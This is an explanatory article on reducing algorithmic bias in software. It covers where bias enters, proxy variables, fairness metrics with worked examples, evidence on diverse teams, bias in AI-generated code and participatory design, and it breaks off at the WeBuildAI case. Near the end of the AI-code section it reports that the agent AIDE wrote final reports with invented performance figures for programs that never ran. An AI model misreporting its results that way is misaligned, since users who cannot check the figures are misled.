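# Reducing algorithmic bias across the software lifecycle

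## How software comes to discriminate and how it is measured

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how software treats groups of people that the purpose of the decision does not justify. A screening tool whose mistakes fall on everyone alike is inaccurate, but it is biased if they consistently fall on women or older applicants. In *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, Hashky and Ragan (2026) also distinguish random error from consistent distortion. They trace much of the distortion to the people who formulate the problem, choose the data, design the model and put it to use.

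Most of the concern is about software that learns from data. Its programmers supply past cases with known outcomes instead of writing the decision rule themselves. A training procedure then fits a rule, called the model, that reproduces those outcomes as closely as it can. Employers use such models to rank applicants, lenders to score borrowers, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. A model trained on past decisions also reproduces whatever was wrong with them. Amazon's recruiting software, which favored men, is a standard example. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) uses it to illustrate a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The attribute in that case was sex; others include race, age and disability.

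### Where bias enters

A data-driven system passes through six stages: purpose, data, training, testing, release and use. At each stage, someone makes a choice that can disadvantage a group. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives examples that fit each stage.

The first step is to define the software's purpose, which means turning a vague aim into a target, the quantity the software will predict. For example, a college that wants successful students has no direct record of success, so it uses grade point average instead. This puts applicants whose strengths show up elsewhere at a disadvantage. The recorded value of the target for a past case is that case's label, and the model learns to reproduce labels even when they are wrong.

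The data can then leave people out. About 45% of the 1.2 million images in ImageNet, which researchers widely use to train image classifiers, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it was worse at recognizing a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. In training, problems often come from fitting one model for everybody. Levels of HbA1c, a blood marker that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, so a single model of diabetic complications may suit no group well, even if the data represent all groups equally.

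Testing should catch such failures, but only if the test cases include the people they affect. In two common face benchmarks, dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images. A commercial system could perform badly on them with almost no effect on its overall score.

At release, the company that built the system (the vendor) passes it to the organization that will use it to make decisions (the deployer). The deployer may work with a different population from the one the data represent. Data that represent Boston, for example, may not represent Indianapolis. In the final stage, use, deployers may apply the system to a task it was not built for. Developers build criminal risk scores to estimate whether a person will commit a future crime, but courts may use them to help set the length of a sentence. Use also affects later data. If managers monitor one group of factory workers more closely,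 they will record more errors in that group, and the next model will learn from those records.

Bias that enters at different stages needs different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She fixes it by collecting more pictures of women, because the original data had too few. A colleague tries the same remedy on a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from human ratings and rates women low. Collecting many more records of women changes nothing, because the human ratings were biased and the new records come from the same raters.

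### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Deleting the column that records sex does not solve the second engineer's problem when other columns carry the same information. *Fairness Through Awareness*, a 2011 paper, calls the deletion "fairness through blindness" and the overlap between columns "redundant encoding." Redlining is an older example of the same problem. A bank that refuses loans to certain neighborhoods can discriminate by race without asking applicants their race. The neighborhood is then a proxy, a variable that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it.

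Software can learn to discriminate without anyone intending it. Suppose past managers rated women below equally able men, and a model is trained to predict those ratings. The ratings contain the managers' preference, and training gives weight to any column that helps predict them. If the data includes a column for sex, that column gets a weight. If not, the weight spreads over columns that correlate with sex, such as a women's college, a sport, or a gap in employment. This can happen even if nobody on the team knows which columns are standing in for sex.

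Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage this does in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They deliberately switched some of the disadvantaged group's favorable training labels to unfavorable, then trained models without the protected attribute. They left the test data unchanged. To gauge the strength of the proxies, they trained a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining columns and scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

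In a census dataset on income, the remaining columns predicted a person's sex with an AUC of 0.93. Switching a fifth of the women's favorable labels to unfavorable widened the gap between men and women in true positive rate (the share of a group's qualified members who receive the favorable decision) from 0.08 to 0.21. Switching all of them widened it to 0.55. In an employment dataset where the proxies for ethnicity were weak, with an AUC of 0.68, switching all of the disadvantaged group's favorable labels widened the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09. The gap grew less because a model with weak proxies cannot identify which group the corrupted labels belong to, so the harm spreads to the advantaged group as well.

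Résumés contain many proxies for gender and ethnicity. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021), the researchers removed names, gendered words and hobbies, but a simple model based on word frequencies could still distinguish men's résumés from women's with an AUC of 0.75. Language models pick up far more of these cues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. They then gave the variants to 18 language models.

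The models inferred ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 (F1 is an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect). The model that the researchers examined more closely relied almost entirely on languages, and its score fell from 0.97 to 0.13 without them. Inferring gender took several weaker hints together. The score was 0.47 with languages alone. Adding activities raised it to 0.77, then adding volunteering raised it to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

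Although the qualifications were identical, résumés with markers of Chinese men most often ranked first, and those with Malay and Indian markers tended to rank last. Tan and colleagues deliberately picked stereotyped markers, so the experiment shows how the models can respond to strong cues but does not estimate how often real applicants lose a job this way.

Some proxies are facts that an employer would want to keep on a résumé. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added membership of a college alumni network to anonymized résumés. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). A college also signals prestige and region, so a difference in treatment may not come from race. But the bias shrank significantly when the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of race,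 which they had located with a separate dataset. Having software write the résumé doesn't solve the problem either. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender could still be recovered from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymization and gender-neutral rewording.

Ceccon and colleagues found that removing the strongest proxies one by one weakened the effect of biased labels. But removing proxies also removes information relevant to the job. Membership in a robotics club, for example, can indicate technical interest as well as gender. In *Degendering Resumes*, the only version that hid gender completely left the screening model useless. A team that keeps no record of the protected attribute also cannot compare outcomes by group, which every common measure of disparity requires.

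### Measuring a disparity

In a hypothetical example, a hiring program decides which applicants get an interview. We assume for now that someone knows which applicants are really qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified | 330 (55%) | 180 (45%) |
| Selected | 300 | 140 |
| Selected and qualified | 264 | 117 |
| Selected but unqualified | 36 | 23 |

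Three rates per group are enough to compute the measures. The selection rate (SR), the share of a group that receives the favorable decision, is 300/600 = 0.50 for A and 140/400 = 0.35 for B. The true positive rate (TPR) is 264/330 = 0.80 for A and 117/180 = 0.65 for B. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of a group's unqualified members whom the screen selects, is 36/270 = 0.133 for A and 23/220 = 0.105 for B.

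The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The other three measures are differences, here in the absolute form that Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, give:

- Impact ratio = SR(B) / SR(A) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70
- Statistical parity difference = |SR(A) − SR(B)| = 0.15
- Equal opportunity difference = |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| = 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15
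- Average odds difference = ½ |(TPR(A) − TPR(B)) + (FPR(A) − FPR(B))| = ½ (0.150 + 0.029) = 0.09

A ratio of 1 or a difference of 0 means no disparity. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny. This screen would have reached 0.8 if it had selected 160 people from group B, 20 more than it did.

The first two measures use the same two selection rates but can give different impressions. A difference of 0.15 between rates of 0.95 and 0.80 yields a ratio of 0.84, which passes. The same difference between 0.20 and 0.05 yields a ratio of 0.25.

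The serious conflict is between measures that ignore qualification and measures that depend on it. If q is the qualified share of a group, then

SR = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR.

Suppose a team repairs the screen so that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. The selection rates then differ by (q(A) − q(B)) × (TPR − FPR). With group A's rates, the difference is 0.10 × 0.667, or about 0.07. It disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified members, or if TPR equals FPR, which makes the screen worthless because it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Even a flawless screen, which would select exactly the 330 and 180 qualified people, would have a statistical parity difference of 0.10. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, call the general result the impossibility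 theorem.

Some alternative versions of the screen illustrate the conflict. Group A's results stay the same in all of them except the lottery, which selects half of each group at random.

| Version of the screen | Selected from B (qualified) | Impact ratio | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As built | 140 (117) | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
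| Same TPR and FPR as A | 173 (144) | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same selection rate and TPR as A | 200 (144) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Less accurate for B | 179 (117) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Lottery | 200 (90) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the error rates match, the two groups are still selected at different rates. Matching the selection rates as well as the true positive rates means selecting 56 unqualified people from group B, about a quarter of its unqualified applicants, compared with 13% in group A. An employer could defend either approach, and arithmetic alone can't settle which one to use.

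The "less accurate" version is more worrying. Like the original, it rejects 63 qualified members of group B, but it accepts 62 unqualified ones instead of 23. It is a worse screen for everyone involved, yet it clears the four-fifths threshold. Its average odds difference is nearly zero because the two errors have opposite signs and cancel. Only the equal opportunity difference still reflects the qualified people it rejected.

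The lottery gets a perfect result on all four. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of résumé screening, warns that an apparently neutral tool may simply be bad at its task, and the lottery is an extreme case of this. A disparity figure therefore means little without an accuracy figure.

Ceccon and colleagues tie the choice of measure to the quality of the labels. Statistical parity needs no labels, which makes it useful in employment and credit, where reliable labels are hard to get. Equal opportunity suits health care, where a reasonably accurate diagnosis exists and a missed diagnosis does great harm. In hiring, biased labels can make equal opportunity understate the gap between groups. Suppose that past managers underrated 40 qualified members of group B, so the records list them as unqualified, and that the screen rejected all 40. The recorded true positive rate is still 0.65, but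 the actual rate is 117/220, or 0.53, and the gap between the groups is nearly twice the reported one. Statistical parity has the opposite weakness, since it counts a real difference in qualifications as a disparity.

Researchers have no clear favorite among fairness metrics. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies and found average odds difference or a related metric in 26, statistical parity in 25 and equal opportunity in 24.

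All of these measures also depend on how the team defines the groups. When there are two protected attributes, Chen and colleagues split the population into every combination, such as non-white women, and report the largest gap between any two. In the Singapore experiment, when the models scored résumés one at a time, those with markers of Malay women ranked lowest. Comparing résumés by gender alone or ethnicity alone would have made this harder to see.

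### What the literature proposes and what it has shown

Advice on managing fairness is plentiful. Nguyen and colleagues collected 65 blog posts, reports and other non-academic documents and sorted the passages on managing fairness by practice. There were 55 passages on model training and mitigation methods (technical changes intended to reduce a disparity), 31 on monitoring, 30 on data practices, 14 on requirements and policy, and 9 on testing.

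In the same documents, the writers attribute unfairness to the data in 112 passages and to the design of the model in 48, yet they mostly recommend doing something during training. Part of this mismatch comes from how the methods were sorted, since the training category includes methods that reweight or resample the data. Still, only 14 passages concern requirements and policy, which a team can settle before it collects any data.

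Academic work has a similar emphasis, but focuses much more on testing. Of the 95 studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed, 46 dealt with implementation, 38 with testing, 9 with maintenance, and 7 each with planning and deployment (a study could count at several stages). *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering* (Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, 2024) identifies 28 practices from 135 studies, ranging from interviews with legal and domain experts at the start to analysis of the model's outcomes after release. Seven of them concern data preparation. The less technical proposals appear in *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of earlier reviews. They are setting fairness requirements in advance, including stakeholders, educating developers and users, auditing, and legal regulation.

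A catalog of this kind records suggested practices. Voria and colleagues illustrate each practice by describing how a team might apply it to COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending, but these examples are hypothetical and have no measured results. Among the journal and conference papers behind the catalog, 77 proposed a solution and 15 were evaluation research. For model building, 27 papers made proposals and two evaluated existing ones.

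Researchers who propose a method usually test it, but typically on a public dataset. Of the 95 studies Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed, 48 used the same census income data. Such a test can show that a method changed a metric on old records. Showing that it made a company's hiring less unequal would require comparing outcomes by group, with and without the method, for decisions about real people. Few studies can make that comparison. Nepomuceno and Petrillo rated only 11 of the 95 at the highest levels of technological readiness, and in 82 every author worked at a university or research center. The software is often short-lived too. Of 62 open-source fairness repositories that Mim checked, 20 were actively maintained.

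Bias corrections can disappoint when researchers test them under the constraints of a real organization. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used student records from a public college in Ontario to study early warning systems, which flag students who may need help. Colleges often buy these systems and cannot alter the model. The researchers simulated that situation with a system built for research and tested six corrections that a buyer could apply to a finished product. The corrections shifted disparities without consistently reducing them. Some fairness metrics converged, as they would on a vendor's dashboard, but errors affecting particular groups of students persisted or grew.

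## Assembling a mixed team

Advice to build a diverse team usually merges two proposals. One is to mix disciplines, so that lawyers, social scientists and domain experts work alongside the engineers. The other is to mix demographic backgrounds, such as sex, ethnicity and disability. The reasons for them differ. A lawyer knows things about discrimination law that most engineers don't. A woman on an otherwise male team may know no more about algorithmic bias than her colleagues, but she may notice a problem they would miss. A company can also follow one proposal and ignore the other, for example by hiring engineers from five countries but nobody from another discipline.

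### What each discipline contributes

Engineers write or supervise the code at every stage. But many of the choices that let bias in depend on facts that the data do not contain. In a hiring project, these people might supply them:

| Stage | What the team has to decide | Who is likely to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Whether managers' ratings are a reasonable target | A personnel specialist who has seen how managers rate people |
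| Data | Which applicants never made it into the records | Recruiters, and social scientists who study the labor market |
| Training | Which columns the model may use | A lawyer for protected attributes, recruiters for relevance to the job |
| Testing | Which groups to compare, and by which measure | A lawyer and a statistician |
| Release | Whether the deployer's applicants resemble those in the data | The deployer's own recruiters |
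| Use | Whether recruiters follow the ranking or overrule it | A user researcher who watches them work |

An outsider can probably save the most work at the first stage. The engineer in Suresh and Guttag's example, who collected more records of women to no effect, needed someone who knew how the ratings came about. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, cite earlier research that similarly found unfairness could enter a project from the start when data scientists and business staff had different ideas of the problem. They also cite research showing that AI teams often treated fairness as a technical matter and left out the people with the most relevant legal, policy or domain knowledge.

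Their own study may reflect this. They held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, all of whom had worked on fairness with people in other roles. Two of the 23 were subject matter experts, and none was a lawyer.

### How the collaboration fails

People from different disciplines often lack a shared vocabulary. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries and found that some at first confused fairness with accuracy. The paper also gives an example of a vague requirement, that a loan system must treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background." A developer cannot test this because it might mean equal selection rates or equal error rates, which usually conflict.

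People from different disciplines also disagree about what counts as evidence. Some practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study turned fairness concerns into numerical metrics because developers were used to working with numbers. Others attached fairness work to reviews that the company already required, such as privacy assessments. Deng and colleagues call both tactics "piggybacking," and the practitioners who used them worried about compromising their aims. A team that relies on metrics might, for example, drop a problem that a user researcher heard about in an interview because nobody can count it.

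Someone also has to explain fairness to colleagues, often without credit. One machine learning engineer spent free time writing teaching materials for this. A team that depends on such volunteering can lose its expertise as soon as the volunteer gets busy or leaves.

Experts who join a project late can change less. A lawyer who first sees a hiring model a week before release can still object to a column in the data, but changing what the model predicts would mean starting over. The practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed traced fairness problems to early causes, such as unrepresentative data and poor labels. They also said that teams often put model performance, deadlines or unfinished features ahead of fairness.

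Expert advice therefore matters only if someone is able and willing to delay a release over it. Little published evidence shows who holds that power. The reliance on privacy assessments suggests that people who work on fairness often lack a checkpoint of their own. Before work begins, a team can name a person with the power to delay the release and specify which test results would require them to do so. That person should probably not be the one responsible for the delivery date.

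Interviews like these are good at showing where collaboration breaks down, but not whether a team with a lawyer and a social scientist produces less biased software than a team without them. The typical team may also do worse than those in Deng and colleagues' study, which recruited only people already doing this work.

### A randomized trial of programmers and data

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested the demographic proposal more strictly. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write an algorithm that predicts people's math scores from the kind of biographical details that job applications ask for. Each engineer applied the algorithm to 20,000 people outside the training data, which produced 8.2 million predictions. The scores came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew each person's real score, whereas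 an employer rarely knows how good a rejected applicant would have been.

The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed against women | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Skewed against women | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mostly without less bias |
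| Skewed against women | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias from those who applied the paper, but most did not |

In the trial's preregistration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the skewed data a "dataset of convenience" that fits stereotypes about who is good at math. They argue that companies build many real systems this way, training a model on an unrepresentative sample and then applying it to everyone.

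About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a research university and did the task as graded homework. The rest were freelancers, who averaged almost four years of work experience, compared with just over one year for the bootcamp students. Rewards varied at random within each group. According to the registration, students faced one of two pass marks and could earn one of two amounts of extra credit, while freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses based on accuracy. To check for discrimination directly, the researchers also had the algorithms score pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

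Biased data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from extra effort, as engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards. The researchers think this is because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

The reminder's effect is easier to understand with a formula. For a given group of people,

mean squared error = bias² + variance,

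where bias is the average error and variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. Suppose an algorithm puts women's scores 10 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The mean squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. If a reminder makes the engineer more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the error drops to 100 + 225 = 325. The algorithm is now much more accurate, but it still puts women 10 points too low. The numbers are invented, but this is the pattern that Cowgill and colleagues report: the reminder improved accuracy mainly by reducing variance.

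The technical paper worked for engineers who understood and applied it. Most engineers who received it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The success of those who followed it is hard to interpret because they chose to do so and may simply have been better engineers. A company that hands out such a paper cannot assume its whole staff will get the same benefit.

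Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased code. The study was less able to detect a difference for Black and Latino engineers than for women. Women made up 29% of the engineers, but only about 5% were Black or Latino, or roughly 20 people spread over four groups.

VentureBeat reported that individual engineers were about equally biased, but its headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, could leave the opposite impression.

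The confusion probably comes from another result. Prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially among men, so two men were likely to make the same mistakes. This matters if a company averages the predictions of two models. If each model's errors have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the averaged prediction is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2.

Averaging the predictions of two equally accurate models removes half the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but only a fifth if the correlation is 0.6. Cowgill and colleagues found that combining a man's model with a woman's added equally predictive but uncorrelated information, which improved the average.

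This supports mixed teams, but only narrowly. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but if both models underestimate women by 10 points, the average does too. The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterward, so the gain came from averaging and did not require anyone to discuss bias with a colleague.

The published summary gives only the direction of these effects, apart from the one-third figure, and Cowgill's academic CV lists the full study as a working paper. The study is a single trial on one prediction task, with mostly inexperienced engineers. Still, it compares randomly assigned groups against known outcomes, which interviews cannot do.

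### What people on mixed teams report

People who work on diverse teams describe much larger benefits. In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) gathered accounts from 25 professionals on four projects at one software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The projects were sign language translation, predictive models for an oil and gas company, language models for education, and face recognition for a cosmetics company. The professionals credited diversity with exposing bias, encouraging empathy and making decisions fairer, among other benefits.

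The specific examples are more persuasive than the general praise for mixed teams. One participant said a deaf team member made colleagues rethink how people would interact with the product. Another said having someone from the deaf community on the project "completely changed the way we worked." In another case, a team revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo and other visible skin conditions, whom standard models had failed to represent.

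In the first of these cases, the two kinds of diversity overlap, because a deaf colleague who signs is also a subject expert on a sign language project. Such a person may contribute far more than an engineer whose background is unrelated to the product, though the team might have learned some of the same things by consulting deaf users.

These accounts could differ from the trial's results for several reasons. Cowgill and colleagues gave the engineers both the target and the data, so the engineers could not question whether a math score was the right thing to predict, or seek out people missing from the sample. The interviewees thought diversity improved these kinds of choices. The engineers in the trial also had no chance to change a colleague's mind.

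The interviewees had nothing to compare their teams with, so they could not know whether a more uniform team would have caught the problems they remembered a colleague catching. They also could not know which problems everyone had missed. Raising a problem can feel like progress even if the team never fixes it, and De Souza Santos and colleagues did not measure whether the finished systems worked equally well for different groups.

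De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that participants were not anonymous and may have given socially desirable responses. Asking about reducing bias, which nearly everyone supports, may also have led participants to emphasize the benefits of diversity. No participant reported conflict within diverse teams, although earlier research has documented it.

A better test would assign people at random to uniform or mixed teams, let each team choose its own data and target, and compare how the finished software treated different groups. For now, the evidence that representative data reduces bias is stronger than the evidence that demographically mixed teams do, though companies have other good reasons to hire fairly.

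### When an AI model writes the code

AI models now write much of the code that engineers used to write, and researchers have begun to test whether that code discriminates. In a typical test, researchers ask a model for a function that makes a decision about a person. They then run it on profiles that are identical except for one attribute, such as gender, and see whether the decision changes.

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that four models wrote for 343 tasks. One function in the paper accepts journalism majors as suitable journalists unless they are transgender. Depending on the model, between 28% and 61% of working programs changed their decision when a sensitive attribute changed. These totals include changes based on education and employment status, which an employer may have good reason to consider. For GPT-3.5, the worst of the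 four, 21% of programs treated genders differently and 19% treated races differently. All four models are old, and no study in this area covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to them.

Explicit rules like these are easy to spot, but hiring software more often relies on a trained model, where the problem looks worse. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI models to write both explicit if-then rules and programs that train a predictive model on a dataset. Sensitive attributes influenced the decision in about 59% of cases with the rules and about 88% with the training programs. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of deliberately irrelevant ones, such as a person's favorite color, so the AI models were not simply using every column.

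Using race as an input makes it more likely, but not certain, that the trained model will treat races unequally. Bui and colleagues inspected 90 of the programs by hand, and every one used the attributes as ordinary predictors, with no step to correct for bias.

Telling a model to be fair works about as poorly as reminding human engineers to be fair. In Bui and colleagues' tests, a general instruction to avoid biased code left Llama's rate at 86% in training programs. An instruction to avoid "sensitive attributes" lowered it to 57%, and one that listed them by name (race, sex, age and so on) lowered it to 4%. The rates for two other large models also fell below 10%, while the rate for the much smaller CodeGemma 7B fell only from 99% to 76%.

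The list works only if someone on the team knows what belongs on it, so there is good reason to involve a lawyer or a personnel specialist before anyone prompts the model. Even then, proxies can remain in the data, as Bui and colleagues acknowledge.

Asking a model to reason before it writes code has had mixed results. When Rabbi and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to think step by step and ensure fairness, its share of biased programs rose from 61% to 73%. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine other models without mentioning fairness. Reasoning lowered their average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%, but code quality, measured automatically, also fell from 0.72 to 0.59. The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

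Newer commercial models also generate biased code. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) tried four approaches on GPT-4o and Gemini: worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, a combination of the two, and review by several AI agents. Bias remained common after all four.

Rabbi and colleagues also built a software team out of AI agents, each a copy of GPT-3.5 with a different role. A requirements engineer wrote down what the program should do, an architect designed it, a developer coded it, and a tester checked it.

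| Agents in the team | Biased share of working programs |
| --- | --- |
| Developer only | 36.0% |
| Architect and developer | 37.0% |
| Requirements engineer and developer | 33.1% |
| Requirements engineer, architect and developer | 20.8% |
| All four roles | 24.5% |
| All four roles, each told to consider fairness | 31.1% |

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the requirements engineer matters most, because that agent decides which attributes are relevant before coding begins. Their figures fit a slightly different reading, since neither planning role achieved much alone, but together they cut the biased share from 36% to 21%. That drop is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, although the share of programs that ran at all also fell, from 97% to 74%.

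The increase from 24.5% to 31.1% when every agent received a fairness instruction is less certain. Each setup ran only once, on about 290 working programs, so a gap of that size could be due to chance, but the instruction at least did not help.

Rabbi and colleagues then built early planning into a tool. One agent sorts attributes into those the task requires and those the code must not use. Other agents check the finished code against that list and rewrite it up to three times. The rewriting reduced the share of biased programs from 48% to 17%. The starting figure was unusually high compared with the lone developer's 36% in the earlier experiment, but 17% is still the lowest result in the study. Nearly all the remaining bias concerned employment status.

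Members of a mixed team may also get different code from the same assistant. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models ordinary programming problems along with a description of the developer's nationality, gender and experience. Compared with no description, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were correct 1.5 percentage points less often on average. GPT-OSS-120B's were correct 3.4 to 5.7 points more often with every description, so part of the effect may come from having any description at all. The differences are small, but assistants that remember their users could include such details in every request.

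Most of these studies examine code without checking how well the finished system serves each group. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) is a small exploratory study that did check this. The researchers asked two AI agents to build a skin cancer detector from about 17,000 images and tested the results on 656 others, balanced between light and dark skin. The instructions ranged from a dermatologist's plain request to a detailed one that named a fairness metric and suggested methods.

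When one agent, AIDE, was told only to "be fair towards skin tone," it wrote programs that never used the skin tone column. When it was given the detailed instructions, all seven of its programs measured fairness and included steps to improve it, often by giving more weight to rarer skin tones. But the resulting detectors were no fairer. They often did little better than chance on the darkest skin, and reweighting could not make up for that. Programs written by human experts were more accurate and fairer.

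AIDE also had a bug that kept some of its programs from running, but AIDE still produced final reports on them with invented performance figures. A dermatologist working without an engineer might well have believed those figures.

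## Involving affected people in design

Even a diverse team may include no one its software will be used to evaluate. The developers of a hiring program, for instance, already have jobs, so they are unlikely to be screened by it. Participatory design involves the people affected by the software's decisions in designing it. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to Scandinavia in the 1970s, when workers helped design the technology they would use on the job. Those workers were easy to find because they would operate the technology, but people screened by an algorithm often never see it, so a team has to seek them out.

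### Whom to ask

A hiring program most obviously affects applicants, especially those it would reject. Qualified people who never apply, perhaps because they cannot use the online form, are easier to miss. Recruiters operate the program and are worth consulting too, but they lose little when it wrongly rejects someone. A team can find most of these groups by following one application from the job advertisement to the final decision and listing who would be harmed by a mistake at each step.

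Surveying the general public would be cheaper than involving affected people. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested how well that works for welfare benefits. They recruited 987 people in the US, a fifth of them welfare claimants. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely an AI program), where the AI decided one to six weeks sooner but made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. About half answered for themselves, and the rest guessed how the other group would answer, with claimants guessing for non-claimants and vice versa.

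Claimants scored 5.9 points lower than non-claimants on average. Because claimants were a small part of the sample, the overall average was about 1 point below the non-claimants' average and nearly 5 points above the claimants'. An agency that tuned its system to the overall average would mostly be following people who don't claim benefits.

Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, by 6.4 points. In a second study, with 1,462 people in the UK, the researchers paid participants for accurate guesses. Non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by less than 1 point. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, made no detectable difference. These gaps are small on a 100-point scale, but they suggest that asking claimants for their views is better than relying on people who know them.

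### What to ask, and when

The questions should concern decisions that are still open. For a hiring program, they might be these:

| Decision | Question for applicants | Hard to change after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to build it | Should a program rank applications for this job at all? | The employer signs a contract |
| Target | What would show that someone had done this job well? | The team collects labels |
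| Inputs | Which facts about you should not count? | The team trains the model |
| Fair result | What would justify selecting two groups at different rates? | The team chooses its test measures |
| Errors | How much worse is it to reject a qualified person than to interview an unqualified one? | The employer sets the cutoff |
| Use | When should a person check the ranking? | The employer reorganizes its recruiters' work |

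Applicants can answer these questions without understanding machine learning. The answer about errors even converts directly into a setting. Suppose a model estimates the probability p that an applicant is qualified, and applicants consider a wrongful rejection r times as bad as a wasted interview. Rejecting this applicant then has an expected cost of p × r, and interviewing has an expected cost of 1 − p. Interviewing is the better choice when

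p > 1 / (1 + r).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If a wrongful rejection is four times as bad, the cutoff falls to 0.2. An employer would probably prefer a smaller r than applicants would, since it pays for the interviews. The formula assumes that p is about right for every group, and biased labels would make p wrong for some groups.

Teams seem to consult affected people mostly about details. *To be truly participative*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a review of 80 participatory projects, the vast majority of which consulted communities on narrow points of implementation. One way to ask broader questions is to start with the problem instead of the software. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) describes seven online workshops that took this approach to models that predict risk to children. The 35 participants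 included 14 parents affected by the child welfare system. After ten minutes of background, participants discussed what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, then proposed improvements to child welfare both with and without predictive models.

What the team does with the answers also matters. It can merely inform applicants that a program will rank them, consult them but keep the decision, or share the decision by giving them binding votes or a veto. These options correspond roughly to rungs on Arnstein's "Ladder of Citizen Participation," a scale of how much power a process gives to citizens. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites an analysis that applied the ladder to recent research and found that most of it informed or consulted people.

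### WeBuildAI

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) shared the decision with participants by building their preferences into the algorithm. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, often by convenience, so 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. An algorithm would have to balance giving more food to organizations in greater need against keeping drives short.

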